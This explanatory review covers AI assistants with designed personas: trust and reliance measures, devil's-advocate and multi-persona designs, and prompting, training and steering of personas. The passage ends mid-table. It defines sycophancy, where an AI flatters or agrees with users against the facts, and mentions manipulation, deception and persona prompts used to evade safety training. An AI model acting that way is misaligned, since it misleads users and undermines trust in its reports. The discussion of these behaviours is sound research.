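# AI assistants with designed personas: devil's advocates, synthesisers and the effect of personality on user trust

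## What is a persona-based assistant, and how are trust and reliance measured?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Current assistants usually generate their replies with a large language model, a system trained to predict text. A persona-based assistant is one that developers or users have given a particular character or job, such as a blunt critic, a cheerful tutor, or a moderator who draws a group's opinions together. Some researchers hope that a well-chosen character, such as one that objects, will help people make better decisions, while others worry that a likeable one will lead people to accept bad advice. Testing either idea requires a clear definition of a persona and a way to measure what people do with the advice they get.

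Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, define a chatbot's persona as its overall character, including its tone, values and preferences. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines it as behavioural tendencies that recur from one answer to the next, such as siding with the user, admitting doubt or responding with empathy. The behavioural definition is easier to use in experiments, because a researcher can score how strongly each answer shows a tendency without deciding whether the model has a personality in the human sense.

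On either definition, an assistant with no special instructions still has a persona. Ghosh and colleagues point out that popular chatbots typically present a single default character, the friendly and helpful assistant, which developers shape through their choice of training data, post-training (further training in how to answer people) and system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation). So a "neutral" assistant in an experiment still has a character, just a plainer one than the other versions.

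### Tone, traits and role

Tone is the way something is worded, such as warm, terse, formal or chatty. It can change while the content stays the same. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) built a warm and a neutral version of an assistant that gave the same arguments about the budget for a fictional flood barrier. The warm version opened with a greeting that praised the question ("Great question") and added emojis. Warmth here means friendly, caring and validating language. Psychologists treat it as separate from competence because a speaker can have one without the other.

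Traits are broader dispositions, which designers mostly borrow from personality psychology. Extraversion means being talkative and energetic, and agreeableness means being cooperative and quick to accommodate. A trait affects content as well as wording. A very agreeable assistant sounds pleasant, but it may also give way when the user pushes back on a correct answer. Researchers often describe traits in ordinary language. For example, the personas in *Steering at the Source* (2026) include a "passionate" one with vivid, enthusiastic language and a "loser" that lacks confidence and gives up easily.

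An assistant's role is its job in the conversation. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compares a recommender, which states an answer, with an analyser and a devil's advocate, which support the decision less directly. A devil's advocate argues against a view whether or not the view is right. A synthesiser combines the views of several people or models into one statement or summary. A single sentence can be enough to specify a role. For example, one prompt in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives the model the role of a researcher who gathers, evaluates and synthesises information from multiple sources.

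An invented example shows how much an assistant's role alone can change its answer. The director of a ten-person charity asks whether the office should move to a four-day week. She says she leans towards yes and pastes in comments from her staff. Most of them like the idea, the two helpline workers worry about Friday callers, and the bookkeeper wants a trial first.

| Assistant | Answer |
|---|---|
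| Neutral | Probably yes, as a trial. Most of your staff want it, and the main cost is Friday cover on the helpline, which a rota could provide. |
| Devil's advocate | Consider the case against. Someone who needs help on a Friday may not call back on Monday. A rota would leave a few people running a five-day service with fewer colleagues around. And a trial is hard to end once staff have arranged childcare around it. |
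| Synthesiser | Most staff favour a four-day week. The helpline workers' main concern is Friday callers, and the bookkeeper would like a trial before any permanent change. |

If the director had leaned towards no, the devil's advocate would have argued for the four-day week, so the director can't infer from its objections which option the model would recommend if asked directly. The synthesiser gives no verdict, but it still selects which comments to keep and how much weight to give them. A multi-persona interface would show the director several such personas at once. Adding "What a thoughtful question!" to any of the three answers would change its tone but not its role.

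Experiments need to keep these parts separate. If a curt devil's advocate and a friendly recommender lead to different decisions, researchers cannot tell whether the objections or the curtness caused the difference.

### Why people respond socially to machines

People have reacted to the manner of chatbots since the first ones were built. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It matched patterns in what users typed and turned their own words into replies. By most accounts, many early users were convinced that the program understood them, even after hearing its limits explained.

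Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested this kind of observation in experiments in the 1990s, under the name "computers are social actors". In one, people worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism of a teacher who is in the room. They did this even though they knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Nass argued that cues such as language trigger social habits automatically, before people consider whether those habits make sense.

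Similarity attraction is the tendency to like people whose personality resembles one's own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on machines, describes the same tendency towards software. Dominant users tend to prefer programs that phrase advice as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". The recommended action can be identical in both, so a similar manner can make advice more welcome without adding any reason to believe it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also lists perceived similarity between adviser and recipient as a factor that can affect whether people take advice.

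Desai and Rahman argue in *Vibe Check* that the social reflex has grown stronger as assistants have become more fluent. This is plausible, but the classic experiments used simple scripted programs, so they show that the reflex exists without measuring how strong it is towards a language model.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Reliance is that action, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a suggested diagnosis.

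Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note the reverse case, in which someone has little trust in a system but has to rely on it anyway. Research papers often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, arguing that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

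Lee and See also sort the grounds for trust into performance (how well the machine does the job), process (whether its way of working suits the task) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). A persona probably affects these unevenly. Friendly wording can suggest good intentions, which belong under purpose, but it doesn't show how often the answers are right. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and both too much trust and too little have caused problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

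Researchers usually measure trust by asking users to report it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, describe a standard questionnaire that covers six aspects of trust, including the system's competence, its predictability and the perceived intentions of its developers. In their own experiments, they ask users to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every decision. Repeated ratings show how trust changes as people watch the assistant succeed or fail, which a single questionnaire at the end cannot show.

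Measuring reliance means watching decisions. In a sequential design the person answers alone, sees the advice and answers again; in a concurrent design the advice is there from the start. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice. It overstates the assistant's influence, since people would often have reached the same answer by themselves. The switch fraction avoids this by counting only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, and asking how often the person changed to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

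weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. None of these measures shows whether following the advice was wise.

### A worked example with 100 decisions

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The same person can do both often, so researchers have to count them separately.

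The figures below are invented and describe three people who receive the same AI advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions. The advice is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| | Wary user | Selective user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 35 | 56 | 63 |
| Right advice rejected (of 70) | 35 | 14 | 7 |
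| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | 24 | 18 | 3 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice followed) | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Under-reliance (share of right advice rejected) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 59% | 74% | 66% |

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate final accuracy by adding the right advice a user follows to the wrong advice she rejects. For the selective user, that is 56 + 18 = 74, compared with 70 for the AI alone. She does better because she corrects 18 of the AI's mistakes and rejects only 14 of its right answers. A person beats the AI alone exactly when they correct more of its mistakes than they reject of its right answers.

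Suppose a more likeable persona raises the selective user's trust, and she starts to behave like the trusting user. Srinivasan and Thomason note that higher trust does make people more likely to accept a recommendation, other things being equal. She follows 7 more pieces of right advice and 15 more pieces of wrong advice, so her accuracy falls by 8 points to 66%, which is worse than having no human involved. Her trust score would still rise, and researchers who measured only trust might report the new persona as an improvement.

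This can happen without bad luck. The selective user rejected 32 pieces of advice, 18 of which were wrong. Someone who is reasonably good at spotting errors will have rejected mostly bad advice, so accepting even a random selection of it will tend to lower her accuracy. The wary user rejected 59 pieces of advice, 35 of which were right, so more trust would probably help him. Whether a persona that raises trust does good or harm therefore depends on how its users relied on advice beforehand.

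The trusting user follows nine in ten pieces of right advice and nine in ten pieces of wrong advice, so she is not telling them apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats failure to tell one situation from another as a separate source of loss. A persona could change how often people follow advice, how well they tell right advice from wrong, or both.

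Published over-reliance rates also depend on which cases are counted. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. If the selective user had already made the same mistake as the AI in 7 of her 12 wrong cases, and stuck to it, the assistant misled her in the other 5. That is 5 out of 23 disagreements, or about 22%, compared with 40% under the simpler count. Comparing over-reliance across studies without checking the denominator can easily lead to wrong conclusions.

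Reliance is harder to measure in conversations with chat assistants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a conversation often has no single moment of acceptance, that users may adopt only part of an answer, and that advice about careers or relationships has no answer key. They ask what to count when a user agrees with an assistant's argument but does not follow its recommendation. This problem is greater for a devil's advocate, which may recommend nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding measures of outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goals, and of checking, such as whether they opened the sources. Most experiments that report a clear over-reliance figure use quiz-like tasks with known answers, so their results may not fully apply to ordinary conversation.

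### Sycophancy and manipulation

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts or a fair judgement support. The working definition in *Steering at the Source* adds that a sycophantic model adapts its views to the user's apparent stance, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and neither is politeness.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their feelings or bypassing their judgement. It is narrower than persuasion, which Yazan and colleagues define as any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication. For example, an assistant manipulates someone if it changes their mind by inventing a deadline or making them feel guilty for leaving the conversation, but not if it persuades them with accurate evidence.

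## Which assistants with distinct personalities have been proposed and built?

Most chat assistants try to help with whatever the user has decided to do. In 2024 several researchers argued that this readiness to help was a problem, and proposed assistants that question, criticise or even insult their users. Others have since proposed replacing the single assistant with a panel of characters. Microsoft and OpenAI have offered the public a choice of personalities.

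### The case for an assistant that objects

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar (2024) starts from a real exchange in which a professor of American history asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot replied that the "general consensus" was that he was a complex figure who championed democracy but owned hundreds of slaves. Sarkar points out that nobody can mark such an answer simply right or wrong. A historian would ask who formed this consensus, from which sources, and how other accounts differ. Most readers aren't trained to ask those questions, and the chatbot's answer doesn't prompt them to.

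Sarkar proposes an AI "provocateur" that, instead of writing the user's report, would ask where the argument is weak, what the user has assumed and whether the work is worth doing at all. For the Jefferson question, it might add questions about the sources or replace the prose with an argument map, a diagram linking claims to objections and evidence. Much of his evidence comes from classrooms. Gavriel Salomon, for instance, found that software that periodically asked students critical questions produced lasting gains in their reading comprehension. Sarkar warns that such results may not carry over to office work, where people's needs and constraints are very different.

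Two later projects tried the idea on office tasks. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) describes a prototype that builds critiques into a generative AI tool. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people took part in a study of shortlisting with an AI system that suggested factors for judging candidates. The system also offered "provocations", short critiques of its own suggestions along with alternatives. The provocations prompted critical thinking of every kind in Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of thinking skills that runs from recall to evaluation. The findings were qualitative and did not measure the size of the effect, so they do not show that the shortlists improved.

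Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, go well beyond critiques of a draft. They use the term for systems that oppose the user or behave in a dismissive, interrupting or rude way, and they distinguish three types:

- Adversarial antagonism, in which the system is an opponent in a contest that only one side can win.
- Argumentative antagonism, in which it opposes the user's beliefs, values or ideas. A devil's-advocate agent belongs here.
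- Personal antagonism, in which it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character.

The researchers suggest that antagonism could strengthen ideas, build resilience, entertain people or help them reflect on themselves. The evidence is informal. They first tried prompts on themselves, including a "Debbie Downer" that harshly criticises any idea. One of them found it improved brainstorming and kept using it at work. Another researcher got a worse result from Meta's Llama 2 model, which replied that quitting smoking was "a stupid idea".

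Cai and colleagues then ran a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic products. One team designed Holmes.ai, which interrupts users who are about to make a poor decision, such as overspending on food delivery. Cai and colleagues recruited the participants from university mailing lists and their own networks, and asked them to think of ways antagonism could help. The workshop is therefore a decent source of ideas but a poor guide to how many people would want such a product. The researchers say they did not set out to test whether antagonism works.

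Cai and colleagues propose consent, context and framing as safeguards. Users should opt in, know what to expect and be able to stop at any moment. The system should take account of their mood and situation, and either explain its purpose or present its hostility as role play. They add that someone who agrees to harsh criticism of their ideas has not agreed to attacks on their identity.

These rules seem adequate for an assistant that argues, but they fit less well with some of the other techniques on the list, including deception, gaslighting and guilt-tripping. People can sensibly consent to a character lying to them in a role play, because they know it is a role play. It is much less clear that they can consent to an assistant deceiving them about their actual circumstances.

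One objection to assistants that challenge their users is that most people open an assistant to get something done. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula gains nothing from debating whether they need the spreadsheet. Sarkar concedes that "a constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users", and leaves open what kind of provocation to offer and how often. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that users trust overly agreeable models more and rate them more highly. This limits what a challenging assistant can achieve, because people can close one that annoys them, but it doesn't show that agreement serves them better.

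The most promising reply is probably to challenge people selectively. In *It makes you think*, people's experience of provocations depended on the task's urgency and importance, their own expertise and sense of responsibility, and whether they could act on the criticism. An assistant might therefore question a hiring decision but not a spreadsheet formula.

### Several voices in place of one

Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots cause three harms by presenting an apparently finished answer in a single authoritative voice.

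One problem is the loss of reflective thought. A polished answer leaves the user little to do, so people stop comparing explanations and looking for gaps. Another is a narrowing of beliefs, because models have political leanings and tend to validate what users already think. The last is what Ghosh and colleagues call epistemic compression, in which the range of cultures and values shrinks to a few defaults. They cite two studies as evidence. Sorensen and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers are spread, was about 50% lower after post-training. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, different people who used ChatGPT came up with similar ideas, although each person's own ideas were as varied as before.

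The proposed remedy is a multi-persona interface. In a mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond to the same question in parallel. The interface doesn't combine their responses, so the user has to weigh them. The same model typically produces all the responses, which makes the design cheap to build.

Much of the inspiration comes from multiplayer games. In a group battle, one player absorbs the enemy's attacks, another heals the group and another deals damage. Each sees part of the situation, so each has a reason to speak up. Ghosh and colleagues note that players combine these views as a group, whereas the user of a multi-persona interface has to combine them alone. Arguably, a larger difference is that a healer in a game knows things the other players don't, while four personas that run on one model with a shared memory have no private knowledge. Their disagreements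 may therefore reflect little more than their instructions.

Ghosh and colleagues describe eight design dimensions. They listed only the first six in an earlier draft.

| Dimension | What the designer decides, and why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of personas | How many voices to show. People have limited working memory, and games in which one player controls a party typically use three to five. |
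| Diversity | How far the personas differ. If they differ only in tone, they may reinforce the user's bias; if they share no common ground, the user can't weigh them against each other. |
| Presentation | Side by side, in turns, or one main voice with dissent available on request. |
| User control | Whether users pick from ready-made sets or write and edit personas themselves. |
| Change over time | Whether the cast stays fixed. New personas could join to challenge a view that the user is settling on. |
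| Attribution | How to label each voice: by name, colour, ideology or role. People may argue more readily with a peer than with a rival, or the reverse. |
| Weighting and sequencing | Who speaks when. Broad ideas may be more useful early in a discussion and criticism later. |
| Choice of roster | Who decides which personas exist. Users who choose for themselves may invite only comfortable disagreement. |

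These choices interact. Suppose the charity director from the earlier example, who is considering a four-day week, sees four personas. If she chose them all herself and each has a friendly label, she could easily end up with four that all support the idea.

### Do the three harms share one cause?

The practical case for the interface rests on the claim that one design choice underlies all three harms, so one change could address them together. In the earlier draft, the harms have "a common origin" in the single voice. The later version also attributes compression to unbalanced training data and the narrow range of people who rate models' answers, and more cautiously calls the single voice the "enabling condition" that lets all three harms reach the user. Even this weaker claim fits some of the harms better than others.

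On the loss of reflective thought, Ghosh and colleagues cite a trial by Xi and colleagues with 94 university students. Those who used a Socratic agent, which asks questions instead of giving answers, scored higher on research projects and reflective thinking. That agent had only one voice. The benefit seems to depend on whether the user receives a finished answer, and a single assistant can withhold one. Conversely, four personas who each deliver a confident verdict might leave the user to pick the one they like best.

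The narrowing of beliefs starts largely inside the model. For example, Google's Bard (now Gemini) declined questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but answered them in English. If Bard had been divided into four characters, all four would presumably have declined too. Adding agents can even make the problem worse, since Song and colleagues found that several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did.

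Compression is the hardest case for the proposal because some of the evidence of compression comes from personas. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared four models with survey data from Egypt and the United States. The models leaned towards American and Western views however the researchers prompted them, and they did worse when they simulated people of lower social class or with less education. Shi and Haupt asked models to simulate the positions of 277 professional philosophers, and the simulated philosophers agreed on questions that divide the real ones. If a model flattens the differences between the people it imitates, showing several of its imitations side by side won't restore those differences.

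Ghosh and colleagues partly anticipate this. They recommend combining the interface with models built for diversity, such as a main model that works with smaller ones trained on texts from different political or cultural communities. This is sensible, but it means changing the model as well as the display, so the interface is less promising as a single, easy fix.

On this evidence, the single voice looks more like a common channel for the three harms than their shared cause. Showing several views might reduce each harm somewhat. An experiment could test how much the separate voices contribute by giving everyone the same four arguments, either in one answer or split among four named characters. If both groups thought equally hard, the benefit would come from the arguments, which an ordinary assistant could supply.

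Ghosh and colleagues concede several risks. A biased panel could push people towards conformity. A company could also stage a debate with a prearranged outcome, which they regard as more sophisticated manipulation than is possible with a single voice. Weighing several answers takes effort that some users won't want to make. A cast that looks diverse in one culture may leave out important voices in another. And people may learn to predict the Skeptic and ignore it, which they call persona fatigue.

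Their paper is a review with no new data, and they write that researchers know "very little" about what people do with such interfaces over time. In the earlier draft, they describe the user studies they call for as "precisely the work we have not done".

### MultiColleagues, a panel of AI co-workers

Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2026) tested a panel on users in *Towards AI as Colleagues*, but for generating ideas rather than for any of the three harms. Their system, MultiColleagues, lets a person brainstorm with several AI characters who have different occupations, such as user researcher, system architect and market analyst.

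The user picks the colleagues and states a problem. Each colleague drafts an initial response, and the system chooses the most relevant one to speak first. It ranks the colleagues for every later turn by relevance, what the group has already discussed and which views nobody has yet expressed, with a 20% random element to avoid a rigid pattern. The conversation pauses after each message so that the user can reply, let the colleagues continue or call a facilitator agent, which summarises the discussion and asks the user how to continue. A switch changes the colleagues' task from "explore", which produces many ideas, to "focus", which narrows them down.

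Twenty people, mostly students, each used both MultiColleagues and ordinary ChatGPT. Both systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Participants spent about ten minutes with each system working on a problem they chose, and the researchers varied which system came first. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems had the same effect.

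| Measure (average) | MultiColleagues | ChatGPT | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and novelty of ideas, rated by the user (1–7) | 5.95 | 4.97 | below 0.01 |
| Creative exploration, rated by the user (1–7) | 6.00 | 4.95 | 0.018 |
| Sense of control, rated by the user (1–7) | 5.80 | 4.40 | 0.033 |
| Messages the user typed | 8.35 | 4.10 | 0.001 |
| Session length (minutes) | 12.9 | 9.8 | 0.006 |
| Originality, scored by GPT-5 (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.59 | 0.202 |

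Participants rated their ideas as better and more novel when they used the panel, but the separate originality score shows no clear difference. Neither measure is strong, because participants were judging their own ideas and the originality scores came from OpenAI's GPT-5, which Quan and colleagues had not checked against human judges. With only 20 participants, the study could also have missed a modest gain. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to treat user ratings as proof of better ideas.

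The rise in participation is more convincing because it comes from logs. People typed about twice as many words with MultiColleagues. Longer sessions explain part of this, but the rate also rose, from 5.1 to 8.1 words per minute. This partly supports Ghosh and colleagues' claim that an unfinished answer encourages people to join in. One participant said that when the system offered only a point or two at first, "you will proactively join to think and discuss". Another felt that ChatGPT's long opening answers were like a presentation to read.

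The experiment can't show that the personas caused any of these results, because MultiColleagues also had shorter messages, pauses, mode buttons and a facilitator, which ChatGPT lacked. Quan and colleagues say they wanted to compare a whole style of working with the tool people already use, and the comparison is fair for that purpose. Testing the effect of the panel itself would require a version with a single colleague and all the other features.

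Participants also described drawbacks in the interviews. Some had to steer the discussion back to the topic, and one felt "social pressure" from the overlapping voices. Several said they would use the panel early to find ideas, then take the best one to ChatGPT for the details. Quan and colleagues also report that running every AI colleague on the same model limited the diversity of views and sometimes produced similar styles of response, as one would expect from the studies of simulated Egyptians and philosophers.

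### Personality settings in ChatGPT and Copilot

The personalities companies have released to the public are simpler. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added four optional personalities to ChatGPT, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November 2025 it renamed them Cynical, Efficient, Friendly and Nerdy, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky.

These settings mostly change tone. A Cynical ChatGPT makes sarcastic remarks, but its job is still to answer the question. The user also gets only one personality at a time, so in Ghosh and colleagues' terms ChatGPT remains a single-persona assistant, though the user chooses the persona. OpenAI said at launch that all four options met its internal standard on tests for sycophancy. Such tests score the model's answers, so they can't show whether people who choose Candid make better decisions than people who choose Friendly.

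Microsoft came closer to Sarkar's idea in October 2025, when it announced a "real talk" conversation style for its Copilot assistant that would challenge the user's assumptions "with care" and adapt to their mood. It was initially available only to signed-in adults in the United States. The same release included Mico, an animated character with a warm manner, and a group mode for up to 32 people in which Copilot acts as something close to a facilitator agent, summarising discussions and counting votes. The announcement gives no data on how any of these features affects users.

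Windows Latest's *Microsoft rolls out Real Talk for Copilot worldwide* (2026) reported the wider release in January. Real Talk had settings for depth and writing style, drew on what Copilot remembered about the user and let people see its reasoning. Combining these features would have made Real Talk's effects hard to interpret even with good data.

Microsoft had withdrawn Copilot's Real Talk mode by early March 2026. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026), the company archived existing conversations, said the mode had always been an experiment and planned to apply what it had learned across Copilot. It cited "valuable insights" about users who want "more than simple validation from AI", but gave no figures. Its stated aims are also hard to reconcile. In the October announcement, Microsoft said it was "not chasing engagement", but Windows Latest reports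 the company saying that Real Talk was meant to improve engagement.

At least one user missed being contradicted after Microsoft withdrew Copilot's real talk mode. In *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Round Cat Rawlins (2026) praised the mode because it "pushed back, exposed logical flaws" and admitted gaps in its knowledge. One post doesn't show how common that view was. Nor does the withdrawal show that most users disliked the mode, since Microsoft released no usage numbers with its statement. Copilot has since moved towards a single assistant, and *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) describes a September 2026 redesign that unified and simplified it.

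## How is a personality given to a model, and does it change how well the model performs?

Developers can give a language model a persona by describing it in a prompt, training the model on examples of it, or altering the model's internal activity as it generates text. These methods differ in how long the persona lasts and how else they change the answers.

### Prompting

The simplest method is to write the persona into the system prompt. A chat program normally sends this text to the model with every message, along with the conversation so far, and the model predicts a reply that fits all of it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same, so a developer can swap one persona for another by editing the prompt.

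Naming a trait leaves the model a lot to interpret, so some designers spell out the behaviour they want. In *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026) at Amazon did this for a coding agent, which edits software in conversation with a developer. They scored each persona from 1 to 5 on the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and translated the scores into instructions. The "Cautious Guardian", with high conscientiousness and neuroticism, had to propose one low-risk approach and list four or five detailed checks. The "Decision Builder", with high openness and extraversion, had to offer two or three approaches and recommend one in confident language.

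### Further training

Companies shape a model's default personality mainly through post-training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, Anthropic added "character training" to its Claude 3 models to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Companies publish few details of their methods, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a version that anyone can run.

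The researchers began by writing about ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous one, for example, is "not afraid to gently tease". A larger model read the statements and answered a set of prompts in character, while a smaller model answered the same prompts in its usual way. Training then made the smaller model more likely to produce the in-character answers and less likely to produce its own. Finally, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too. This was meant to fill in details of the character that the original statements left out.

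Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas into three models that are small by current standards, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given a persona by a prompt often went back to being the generic helpful assistant, while models trained on one mostly kept it.

The researchers conclude that character training has little or no effect on general ability unless the persona calls for it. That is roughly right, but Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception in their results. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% after training in either of two benevolent personas. Its score on a common-sense reasoning test rose by more than 10 points. A persona trained to give subtly bad advice did much worse on factual questions, as one would expect.

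### Steering

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering changes these numbers directly. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to find the change that corresponds to a trait, which they called a persona vector. The textbook gives the recipe:

1. Describe the trait in words, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. Another model turns this into pairs of system prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
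2. Have the target model answer questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Record the activations at one layer and average them separately for the two sets of answers.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To steer the model, a developer adds a multiple of this vector at every step as the model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × persona vector

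A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the average activations are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, the persona vector is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, steering adds (1, −0.5), so activations of (2, 2) become (3, 1.5).

Developers can also use the vector to predict how strongly a trait will show in a reply. They measure how far the model's activations point in the vector's direction after the model has read the prompt but before it starts to reply. Software could use this to flag a sycophantic reply before the user sees it. The same kind of measurement can identify training examples that are likely to give a model an unwanted trait.

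Steering is hard to get exactly right. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to be sarcastic, some of its answers became long hyphenated strings of capital letters. Steering one trait can also change another. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of two models, found that some traits resist the standard method and that pairs of steerable traits can interfere with each other. It concludes that steering should not be thought of as a set of sliders, one per trait.

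### Why a prompted role can fade

A Socratic tutor is useful only if it keeps asking questions for the whole lesson. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave eight fictional characters to seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The personas faded, and did so faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they asked the characters about themselves. By the end, a text-analysis tool found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from the model's ordinary ones. Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest partly lost them.

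The conversations fitted well within the amount of text each model could read, so the persona description was still available to it. The persona may fade because the growing conversation dilutes the description's influence, while the habits from training remain. Fading can start much sooner than round 100. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2-70B, now an old model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

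*The Assistant Axis* describes the default assistant that a model returns to when its persona fades. Its researchers recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant, which sat near one extreme. Consultants and reviewers were close to it, and ghosts and bards were far away. In two of the models, a synthesiser was among the roles most similar to the default. In one of these, Llama 3.3 70B, "sarcastic" and "flippant" were among the least similar traits. A prompted synthesiser may therefore hold its character better than a sarcastic critic because it is closer to the default, though the researchers did not test this.

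Models can also depart from their default character without a persona prompt. The three models stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when simulated users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. How close a model was to the default depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than on how close it had been before. The models seem to have been responding to the current topic more than gradually losing their default character.

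The proposed remedy, activation capping, adds just enough of the assistant axis to bring the model's activations back up to a threshold when they fall below it. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of ability. It would probably also weaken any persona that a developer deliberately placed far from the default.

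A persona can also disappear because of an ordinary software fault. In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to software that sent the persona prompt only at the start of a session, so the conversation history survived but the instruction to be Paul was lost. When he recreated the fault, the persona failed in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 in which the software sent the prompt every time. A single automated status check could trigger the failure, and 15 checks made it no more likely. A rich conversation with a person just before the prompt went missing kept Paul in character.

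Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. When Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 such agents still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the prompt. A user could easily miss this kind of change.

### Does an expert persona know more?

Prompting guides often recommend opening with a line such as "You are an expert in biology". In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested personas on 2,410 factual questions with four model families and found no improvement over using no persona.

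Later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and how the researchers wrote the persona. Llama 3.1 70B improved on the most tasks, 37%, when given a moderately specialised expert persona. With a very narrow expert persona, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%. Adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered a model's score by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

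*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found clearer harm in small models. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The last two models are versions trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | No persona | Expert matched to the subject | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
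| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
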